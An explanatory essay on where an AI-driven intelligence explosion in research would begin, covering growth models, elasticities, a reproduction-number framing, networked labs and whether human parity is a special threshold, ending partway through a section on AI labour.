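# Where an AI-driven speed-up of research begins, and how steep it would be

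## The question and the terms needed to judge it

AI research is the work of designing, training and testing AI systems, and AI systems now do a good part of it themselves. At the developer Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Better AI can therefore help people build still better AI. If this feedback is strong enough, advances that would otherwise take years could arrive within months or less. Chan and colleagues call such an acceleration an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves that term for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, a far stronger condition that is more clearly called "singular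 growth".

Writers disagree about how capable AI must be before the acceleration starts. The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. This puts the starting point well above any human. In the earlier *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) started with a machine merely "good enough" to work on designing a better one. This defines the threshold by the task, without specifying how capable a machine must be to do it.

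Later writers mostly place the start at around human-level AI. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts) observes that people usually imagine the feedback starting once AI is human-level on at least some tasks, such as AI development. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether progress would accelerate after AI has automated AI research. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* (80,000 Hours) says the leap could come once AI gets close to being able to do that research. Behind this is a simple picture of how much research labour AI could add. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now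 employ thousands.

The opposing view is that the start depends on the shape of a function. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the function in its general form as $\dot{A} = f(A)$, where $A$ is some measure of AI ability and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it rises. How fast AI improves depends on how good it already is, and everything turns on how $f$ bends. The point where the feedback takes hold could then lie in any of four places:

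- Below human ability. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called Good's condition sufficient "but far more than necessary". An AI might make cruder improvements than a human computer scientist, make many more of them, and put each one to use at once in the search for the next.
- At human ability. Mice would do no better than chance at modifying mice, and an AI that cannot yet do computer science might be in the same position. People would then have to carry the work until AI caught up with them.
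- Above it. Matching today's researchers might not be enough. As a practical upper bound Yudkowsky took an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster and along more lines at once than earlier AI designers ever managed. If that could not build something better than itself, neither could people.
- Nowhere. If each equal step in performance takes exponentially more work, millions of von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, and the process dies out in what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle".

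### The loop and its strength

Better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI, through either hardware or software. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Software is quicker. Human or AI researchers find a better training method, which produces a more capable or cheaper system, and the lab almost immediately uses that system to help find the next method.

Weak loops of this sort already exist. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists automated tuning of training settings, automated search for network designs and AI-assisted chip design. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback is common but very rarely goes fast and far enough to dominate anything. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's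 own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is too small a difference for anyone to notice.

The usual measure of such a loop's strength is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If a lab doubles its research staff and discoveries come 41% faster, the elasticity of discovery to staff is one half, because each extra 1% of staff brings about 0.5% more discovery. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more efficient software makes AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.5%, then 1% more efficient software speeds up research by 0.4%. Cunningham and colleagues allow these elasticities to change as AI improves, in ways that depend on the shape of the function. A loop can therefore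 be weak at one level of AI ability and strong at another, and it may later weaken again.

In many models, each trip round the loop improves algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of AI ability. If efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs 900 chips today will need 300 next year and 100 the year after. Genewein and colleagues report roughly that rate for image recognition since 2012, and about sixfold a year for modern AI models across many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues find that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

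Efficiency gains act like extra hardware because they let the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. Modellers can therefore use efficiency to avoid the difficulty of measuring intelligence. But Ord points out that a model built on efficiency describes an explosion of labour, in which researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

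### Exponential growth and faster

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period. If a system's efficiency doubles each year, it goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate keeps rising. If efficiency doubles in the first year, triples in the second and quadruples in the third, it goes from 1 to 2, 6 and then 24.

Singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time, is an extreme case. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes an early version from Yudkowsky. Two years after AI reaches human equivalence, its speed doubles. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doublings take one year, six months, three months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. The example assumes that AI reaches human equivalence and starts counting from there. By contrast, the factorial sequence 1,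 2, 6, 24, ... eventually outgrows every exponential but doesn't reach infinity on any date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow growth into an S-curve well before that point. A singular model may still fit the early part of a rise better than an exponential does.

### Three meanings of "the threshold"

Human parity is the point at which AI can do all the research work that human researchers do, as well and at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues use almost this definition, and they note that people could still be doing the work after that point because of regulation or slow adoption. "Human level" is less precise because it does not specify which human. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, but the average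 human is not an AI researcher. Genewein and colleagues remark that the standard also moves, because people with better tools can do more.

The sustaining threshold is the level of AI ability above which a gain produces more than enough further progress to offset the rising difficulty of the next gain. Above this threshold, progress is self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps speeding up without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In Ord's notation, the threshold is the point where the percentage growth rate $f(A)/A$ starts to rise with $A$.

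People also use "threshold" to mean the moment when someone tracking AI progress can tell that AI's help has made it faster. That moment depends on the quality of the measurements as well as on the AI.

A hypothetical lab with invented numbers shows how these differ. Its staff, budget and stock of computers never grow. Its first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 50% more research work than the one before. But each doubling also improves the lab's AI, which raises the amount of useful work the lab does in a month. If that amount rises by more than 50%, the next doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises by less than 50%, the next doubling takes longer.

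If this lab gets coding assistants that make everyone one and a half times as productive, the current doubling takes 8 months. But the assistants help with only part of the job, and each further doubling raises monthly output by just 20%, so the next three doublings take 10 months, 12.5 months and more than 15 months. The initial speed-up is obvious, even though AI has not reached parity and the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

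Now suppose instead that AI matches the lab's researchers at every task and at the same cost. A dollar buys the same research from either, so on an unchanged budget nothing happens on the first day. From then on, each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. They duplicate one another's work and queue for experiments, and twice the workforce gets through only 40% more. That falls short of 50%, so the doublings take 12 months, then 12.9, then 13.8. The lab has reached parity and is slowing down. (The millions of researchers in the estimate by Chan and colleagues come from AI that does expert work far below the cost of a human expert, which is already well past parity as defined here.)

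In the remaining case, the AI is very bad at choosing which problems are worth working on, so people still have to do that, but it is good enough at everything else that each doubling raises monthly output by 60%. The first four doublings take 12, 11.3, 10.5 and 9.9 months. This lab has crossed the sustaining threshold below human parity, but an outsider with noisy data would struggle to notice for most of the first three years. If the two percentages never changed, the doubling times would shrink towards zero and add up to 16 years. A lab can therefore be above the threshold for over a decade before its progress could fairly be called an "explosion".

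Yudkowsky describes a physical system in which visible rises came before a self-sustaining one, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first human-made critical nuclear reaction by drawing a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. At each step the instruments showed the neutron count climbing and then levelling off, because the reaction could not yet sustain itself. After a further pull of twelve inches, the reaction became self-sustaining, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down.

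AI research may be in a comparable position, with AI speeding it up but not yet setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the gain per point since coding agents appeared at roughly 9%, and think it has been rising. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and it rests on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI.

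Bostrom's "crossover" is a different point. Grace explains it as the stage at which most of the work of improving an AI comes from the AI itself, and Bostrom places it some way after human level in his sketch of the curve. Crossover is defined by who does the work rather than by the pace of progress, so an AI could do nine tenths of the research on its successor while each advance still took longer than the last.

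### What "no a priori reason" means

An a priori reason is one you can know from definitions and logic alone. The claim that there is no a priori reason for the acceleration to start at the human level means that neither the definition of "human-level" nor that of "intelligence" settles where the sustaining threshold lies.

Good's argument looks like such a reason, and his "unquestionably" suggests he thought it was one. Chalmers restated it as a list of premises. Much of what supports them is true by definition, but the crucial assumption is not. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He suggests it could fail through diminishing returns, if a 10% increase in intelligence yields 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that series continued forever,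 every machine would be more intelligent than its maker, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point. This is true however far the first machine exceeds human ability, so a machine could meet Good's definition and design a better one without setting off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reach the same conclusion about Good's argument on economic grounds, because ideas may get harder to find and the loop may run short of some input it needs.

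Parity leaves the same gap. It means that AI can replace every researcher, but a lab's gain from this depends on how much extra researchers add and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder, which the definition doesn't specify.

Evidence could still put the sustaining threshold at or near human parity. For instance, if a few tasks that only people can do held up all the others, the feedback might stay weak until AI took over the last of them. Whether research works that way is an empirical question. The claim is not evidence for an early start either. Chalmers wrote that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level", but added that humans are the clearest case of a system able to amplify intelligence, and that it is not obvious that anything less intelligent could do it. Yudkowsky guessed that the trigger lay somewhere between an improved genetic algorithm (a program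 that designs by trial and selection) and his fast von Neumann, and said that this guess rested mostly on prior ignorance.

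## Finding the point where the feedback sustains itself

To do better than guess, a modeller has to write down the function that links AI ability to progress and see where it bends. Most modellers borrow that function from the economics of innovation. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a family of models in which a country with more researchers grows faster. The record of industrialised countries contradicted them, because the number of researchers rose steeply through the twentieth century while growth rates stayed roughly constant. In the form that writers on AI now use, the repaired equation is

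$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which for AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers working at the same time try the same ideas and spend some of their time coordinating. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the staff raises the rate of discovery by only 52%, because $2^{0.6}$ is about 1.52.

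The exponent $\beta$ accounts for the exhaustion of easy ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both were among the easier gains, and nobody can discover either of them again. Dividing the equation by $A$ shows what this does to the percentage growth rate:

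$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta\,\frac{L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.8 and the staff never grows, each doubling of $A$ cuts the percentage growth rate to 57% of what it was. Progress continues, but its growth is slower than exponential.

A constant growth rate requires $L^{\lambda}$ to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$. $A$ then grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the rate of $L$, and $\lambda/\beta$ is $r$, the returns to research effort. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.8, $r$ is 0.75, so a lab on a steady path gets three quarters of a doubling in efficiency each time its research effort doubles. On such a path, cumulative research grows at the same rate as current research, so Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, can define $r$ as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In Jones's model, the extra researchers came from a growing population, and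 long-run growth depended on how fast the population grew.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

Suppose now that AI does all the research. A stock of computing power $C$ runs as many AI researchers as the efficiency of the software allows, so $L = CA$. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, made the same move in 1985 for AI labour that speeds up chip development, as Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Substituting $CA$ for $L$ gives

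$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ constant, the percentage growth rate rises with $A$ if $\lambda > \beta$ and falls if $\lambda < \beta$. The feedback therefore sustains itself in the standard model when $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the rate of discovery by $2^{\lambda}$, but the next doubling is also $2^{\beta}$ times as hard. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.8, the next doubling takes 15% longer than the last one. If $\beta$ is instead 0.5, $r$ becomes 1.2 and the next doubling takes about 7% less time. These changes are small for a single doubling, but they compound, so progress keeps slowing in the first case and keeps accelerating in the second.

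The growth exponent is the power of $A$ in the equation for $\dot{A}$, which is $1+\lambda-\beta$. Ord calls it $r$, so it can be confused with $\lambda/\beta$. The two cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and $\lambda/\beta$ is 1.2.

A toy model from Forethought shows the threshold without any exponents. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, progress slows, with the three doublings taking 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second doubling needs only 3 papers, it takes 1.5 months, and if the requirement keeps rising by half each time, progress accelerates so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 8 months. The threshold between the two cases is where the requirement exactly doubles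 each time. In the slowing case, total papers written eventually triple with each doubling of efficiency, which makes $r$ about 0.63. In the accelerating case they rise by half, and $r$ is about 1.7.

### Adding up the loops

The substitution $L = CA$ assumes that people do none of the research and that doubling efficiency exactly doubles research labour. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule that needs neither assumption. They trace every route by which better algorithms affect the discovery of still better ones, multiply the elasticities along each route, add the products, and compare the total with one. If the total is exactly one, 1% more efficient algorithms bring 1% more discovery, which keeps the percentage growth rate constant. As algorithms improve, the growth rate falls if the total is below one and rises if it is above one.

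In the baseline model, better algorithms affect further research by two routes. In the direct route, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. The elasticity of this route in Jones's equation is $1-\beta$, and studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors put it well below one. In the other route, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more research. Suppose 1% more efficient software speeds up research by 0.4% along this second route. The total elasticity then exceeds one, as the rule requires, only if the direct elasticity is above 0.6, so $\beta$ must be below 0.4. If AI does all the research, as in the previous derivation, the AI route contributes $\lambda$. The total is then $1-\beta+\lambda$, which exceeds one when $\lambda > \beta$, the same condition as in that derivation.

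The three-factor version splits the AI route into its links. Let $m$ be the percentage by which AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and $p$ the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. The response of discovery to research effort is $\lambda$, as before. The condition is then $(1-\beta) + \lambda p m > 1$. Subtracting $1-\beta$ from both sides and dividing by $\beta$ gives

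$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times p \times m > 1$$

The first factor is $r$. The familiar test of whether $r$ exceeds one is therefore the special case in which $p$ and $m$ multiply to one, so that every percentage gain in efficiency passes through in full to research effort. (The division works only if $\beta$ is positive. Otherwise the direct route would sustain an acceleration without any help from AI.)

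Splitting the condition this way shows what to measure. When growth is steady, $r$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Studies of how performance rises with training compute can help estimate $m$, provided that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way.

The hardest factor to estimate is $p$, because nobody has a good account of how AI capability turns into research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it indirectly from budgets. If a lab spends its money well, an input's share of the research budget equals its elasticity, so a lab that spends a tenth of its budget on running AI would get about 0.1% more research effort from 1% more AI labour. Estimating $p$ also requires a way to convert capability into labour, since a slightly better model is equivalent to some number of extra copies of the old one.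 On this reasoning, $p$ rises as labs move spending from people to AI, and the loop can strengthen even if $r$ stays constant.

All of this concerns algorithmic efficiency. The feedback loop requires only skill at finding better algorithms, so efficiency could accelerate while AI's broader abilities do not, for example if those abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by adding a term for how the link from efficiency to broad capability changes as efficiency rises. If that link weakens fast enough, broad capability does not accelerate even though efficiency does.

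### A reproduction number for research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related condition from the mathematics of stability. The model follows a small improvement in AI research capability around the loop to see whether its effects grow or shrink, much as an epidemiologist follows one infection. The result is a reproduction number:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\text{recursive gain} \times \text{fraction transmitted}}{\text{rate at which research hardens}}$$

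Burtsev measures capability by how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. Recursive gain is how much a rise in capability would increase research productivity if the lab could use everything the AI produced. The fraction transmitted, which Burtsev calls operational closure, is the share of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment. The hardening rate is how quickly further improvement gets harder as capability rises.

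In an invented example, a lab has a recursive gain of 4, a transmitted fraction of 0.5 and a hardening rate of 2.5, so its reproduction number is $4 \times 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.8$. An improvement that gives the lab an advantage of 100 units leads to an advantage of 80 in the next round, then 64, then 51, and its effects die out. If the lab then fixes its workflow by building faster tests, clearing the queue of AI-written changes awaiting review, and training successors more often on what its AI has found, the transmitted fraction rises to 0.75. With the model unchanged, the reproduction number becomes 1.2, which is above the threshold of 1, and the same advantage grows to 120, then 144, then 173.

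The fraction transmitted is a property of the organisation, so evaluating a model in isolation would not measure it. It is also distinct from autonomy. A lab can keep many people in the loop and still transmit most of its gains if those people check and adopt AI-generated work efficiently. Even a fully autonomous system transmits little if most of its output fails evaluation or never reaches the successor. The fraction can also fall as output rises, because reviewers and the machines that run experiments have limited capacity.

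Burtsev's condition agrees with the economists' in the case both cover, the version of Jones's equation in which AI does all the research. There the recursive gain is $\lambda$, the hardening rate is $\beta$ and the transmitted fraction is one, so the reproduction number is $\lambda/\beta$, which is again $r$. Reaching the same condition by a different method is some reassurance about the algebra, but it isn't evidence about the actual values of these three quantities, which Burtsev says existing data don't separately identify.

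### Why human ability does not appear

Each of these conditions compares how much more research a given gain produces with how much harder the next gain becomes, and none specifies a level of ability.

Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that all start from the same capability and differ only in recursive gain. The transmitted fraction starts at one half and rises with capability, and research gets steadily harder as capability approaches a fixed limit. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, halfway to that limit, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) four fifths of the way. Burtsev used surveys of experts to set the pace of progress without feedback, so that AGI arrives in 2050 in that case. The dates are arbitrary, and only the comparison between rows matters.

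| Recursive gain | Reproduction number at the start | Years to the AGI mark | Further years to the ASI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

At the same capability, the systems with gains of 6 and 15 start above the threshold, and those with gains of 0.5 and 3 start below it, so capability alone does not determine which row applies.

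Human ability can still matter indirectly. If tasks that only people can do slow down the rest, $p$ could jump when AI takes over the last of them, which would put the threshold near human parity. But the threshold could also come earlier or later. If $r$ were 3, the product of $p$ and $m$ would need to be only a third, and partial automation might be enough. If $r$ were 0.8, the product would need to be 1.25, and an AI workforce that grew at the same rate as efficiency would fall short even if research were fully automated.

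### Fast progress on either side of the threshold

The condition $\lambda > \beta$ contains neither the productivity constant $\delta$ nor the stock of computing power $C$. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and an AI-run lab buys ten times as many computers, its efficiency grows about four times as fast, but its $r$ doesn't change. Burtsev finds the same in the stability model, where faster research strengthens the feedback and brings on the harder problems sooner, in equal measure. Computing power can still have an indirect effect. For example, it might let a lab test more of what its AI proposes, which would raise the transmitted fraction.

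Rapid progress is therefore not enough to show that a lab has crossed the threshold. Forethought works through a case in which $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling of software takes a month. The next four take longer each time, at 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, yet software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. In the simulations, the system with a gain of 0.5 never comes near the threshold, but it still reaches the ASI mark 22 years sooner than it would without feedback.

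Rapid progress isn't necessary either, because the rate at which gains amplify starts from zero at the threshold and rises smoothly. (The delay before an improvement feeds back into research also affects how quickly the amplification shows, though not where the threshold lies.)

A chart of benchmark scores doesn't by itself show whether a lab has crossed the point where the feedback sustains itself. A steep rise is equally consistent with a large budget and a strong feedback loop, and progress could still look slow at a lab that has just crossed. Burtsev instead proposes estimating the gain and the hardening over several development cycles to see whether each increment of research capability is getting better at producing the next.

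### Labs that cross together

Labs copy one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and build on the same tools, so an improvement at one raises research productivity at others. Suppose two labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each gains another 0.4 from every unit of gain at the other. If both start with a gain of 100, each has $70 + 40 = 110$ after one round and 121 after two. The two labs together are above the threshold, although either would be below it alone.

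The gains have to travel in both directions. If the first lab picks up 0.8 from the second but passes back only 0.05, total borrowing is slightly higher than before, but the factor by which the pair's gains multiply each round settles at $0.7 + \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.9$, so they die out. For any number of labs, Burtsev puts these figures in a table with one row and one column per lab and calculates its spectral radius. This is the overall factor per round once the proportions between labs have settled. The group is above the threshold if that factor exceeds one, and auditing each lab separately would not show whether it does.

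Three further simulations, again with invented parameters, show the trade-offs. In one, a leading lab that sits exactly at the threshold and shares little reaches AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later. In an open network, every lab is below the threshold on its own and research effort is 20% lower, but strong sharing cuts the time from AGI to ASI to 2.8 years. In a race between global blocs with 20% extra effort, AGI arrives earliest, after 9.0 years, but ASI takes about 4.5 more. In these simulations, extra effort shortened the time to AGI, while connections between labs did more to shorten the time from AGI to ASI.

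The same mathematics applies when the feedback runs through several parts of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues add routes in which AI raises revenue or national output, which pays for more computing power and data, which make AI more capable. These routes can push the total feedback past the self-sustaining threshold when better algorithms alone would not. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect several research sectors in this way. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces singular growth within six years. Whether a process counts as self-sustaining therefore depends on which parts of the economy one includes. A software lab that needs a steady supply of new chips isn't self-sustaining by itself, but the lab and the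 chip industry together might be.

### Falling back below

A system can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. In Burtsev's simulation with a recursive gain of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75 and passes one about a fifth of the way to AGI, as the lab gets better at transmitting its gains. It peaks at about 1.06, then drops below one again roughly three fifths of the way there, because research has become harder. Nobody in that world would have seen an explosion, but the progress made during the episode is kept, and AGI arrives 11 years earlier than it would have without feedback.

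In this model the fall is inevitable, because research becomes infinitely hard at the limit while the gain stays finite. Burtsev treats the limit as belonging to one research paradigm. A new model architecture could move the limit outward and start another acceleration, so the long-run path might be a series of accelerations separated by slower periods.

Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end because AI can speed up only part of the work or because algorithms approach their limits. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each responsible for half the cost, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, and the loop weakens as the other process accounts for more of what remains. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already achieves half of a chip's theoretical maximum performance can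 become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early boosts where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in the design of new architectures. If so, a spurt in the easily checked work would be weak evidence that the whole loop can sustain itself.

Eth and Davidson accept that $r$ must eventually reach zero, because fixed hardware can support only so much intelligence. They see no good reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI able to automate research. Developers will probably train such a system with far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests a lot of room for more efficient learning. This supports a long run above the threshold if $r$ starts above one, but it doesn't show that $r$ starts there.

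### What the models take for granted

The equation's power-law form is an assumption. A power law such as $A^{1-\beta}$ means that every doubling of technology makes the next one harder by the same proportion. Eth and Davidson defend this with evidence from other fields. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell by steady percentages as cumulative production rose over several orders of magnitude, and income per person and research effort have both grown exponentially, with research effort growing faster. They also admit that this assumption is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis. The evidence on production costs, in particular, reflects learning from production more than research.

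Without the power law, growth still speeds up wherever the total elasticity exceeds one, but it need not become singular, meaning infinite in finite time. In the power-law model, any growth exponent above one leads to singular growth. Ord shows that this isn't true in general with the equation $\dot{A} = A \log A$, whose percentage growth rate, $\log A$, rises forever without the growth becoming singular. He thinks such a form is plausible if, for example, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows. However, any gains from teamwork would have to outweigh the effects of duplicated effort and of ideas getting harder to find, and he calls the range of functions that speed up in this way without becoming singular narrow.

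A more doubtful assumption is that research labour can be added up as a single quantity, $L$, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative is to split research into tasks that depend on one another, and to separate two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

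With that change, $r > 1$ is no longer enough. Efficiency gains alone produce ever more AI labour for the same tasks, until the tasks that only people can do limit progress. Capability gains alone spread the same computers over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own return, calculated much as $r$ is, and whether the acceleration sustains itself depends on the smaller of the two. In this model AI never takes over every task, but the acceleration can still sustain itself if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. The standard condition still applies to efficiency gains, but a measured $r$ above one would not show whether the return on capability gains is also high enough.

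The standard derivation also treats thinking as the only input to progress. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that if progress also depends on experiments, and better software doesn't greatly reduce the resources those experiments need, the simple model overstates the case for a runaway. But the derivation also understates the case for acceleration overall, because it holds computing power constant, which won't be true in practice.

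The last assumption is that human and AI effort, once converted to a common unit, run into rising difficulty in the same way. Historical values of $r$ carry over to AI only if this holds, because they all come from people working with a growing supply of computers. Cunningham and colleagues make the assumption explicitly, since they could not use historical data without it. If AI researchers think of different ideas from people, or exhaust the obvious ones sooner, the old value of $r$ would no longer apply at the point where it mattered most.

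## Judging whether human research ability is a special point

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration contains no term for human ability. It could still first hold when AI matches human research ability, if research changes sharply once people are no longer needed. The reasons for expecting such a change have little in common, so they need separate answers.

### People as the rate-limiting step

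*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) gives the most direct reason for treating human research ability as a special point. An AI might be clever enough to run a household and still be no use in an AI laboratory. Until an AI can compete there with the best human minds, Loosemore and Goertzel expect "just growth as usual", because the depth and speed of human thought will still be the "rate-limiting step". They date the start of the explosion to when a well-qualified AI begins work in the laboratory.

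Some of this is a matter of definition. They follow what they take to be Good's usage, but accept that "intelligence explosion" could meaningfully describe a much longer process that began before AI. They would also count a century-long climb to a thousand times human ability as an explosion "of sorts". A start date chosen by definition doesn't show how steep progress is before or after it.

The claim about the rate-limiting step has more substance, but it doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Human thought can limit the rate of research even while each result requires less and less of it. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency cuts the human thinking behind a result by a third, and the following doubling needs 40% more results. The human hours per doubling then fall by about 7% each time, so progress accelerates even though people remain the rate-limiting step throughout.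 Growth would stay "as usual" until parity only if weaker AI saved researchers almost no time, which is roughly true of a household robot in a laboratory but not of a system that writes most of the laboratory's code.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asked whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and whether humans have reached it. The theory of computation has a similar threshold. Any machine above a fairly modest level of complexity can run every program that any other machine can, given enough time and memory. If humans had only just reached the equivalent level for learning, the human level would be special in itself.

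Hall first argues against such a level from experience. Every animal's learning has a limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. People settle into a stable understanding of the world as they mature, and none has ever improved without limit. Programs designed to extend themselves, such as Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, stopped making progress. Hall also objects on theoretical grounds that a fast learner needs strong built-in assumptions, which narrow what it can learn.

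On the other side, Hall cites Solomonoff's proof that an ideal predictor would eventually find any regularity in its data. No real computer can run that predictor, but there is no obvious barrier to ever-closer approximations. Hall finds an argument from science most compelling. Any one scientist has a limited memory and lifespan and may get stuck in a wrong assumption, but the scientific community replaces its assumptions and shows no upper bound on what it can learn. He concludes that the level exists and that the community has reached it, though the average individual may fall just short. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off. Self-improvement could compound without limit only if there were a community of AIs that matched research scientists.

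Hall's estimate puts the threshold close to human research ability, but the evidence for it is thin. The figure of 140 is an estimate of the IQ a research scientist needs, and Hall notes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. More importantly, his threshold is about what a mind could learn given unlimited time, while the sustaining threshold is about whether the next gain comes sooner than the last. A community able to improve forever might still improve more and more slowly. And if the scientific community has already reached Hall's threshold, an AI working within it only has to raise the community's output enough, without reaching the threshold alone, so Hall's threshold would matter most for an AI working without people.

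### When AI labour overtakes the headcount

Parity might instead matter because it would make a very large number of AI researchers available. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a word or part of one. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

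The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as the models in those tests. If it cost a thousand times as much at first, the central estimate would fall to 20,000 researchers. That is still more than the thousands a leading company employs, but the jump would be much smaller. The workforce also wouldn't appear suddenly on the day of parity, because the same computers could have run just as many copies of a slightly worse AI the day before.

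Even so, steady growth in AI labour can look sudden when people are doing most of the work. Suppose a field has 1,000 human researchers, and AI labour starts at the equivalent of 10 more and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | AI labour, in researchers | Total labour | Rise over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,010 | |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 82% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 450% |

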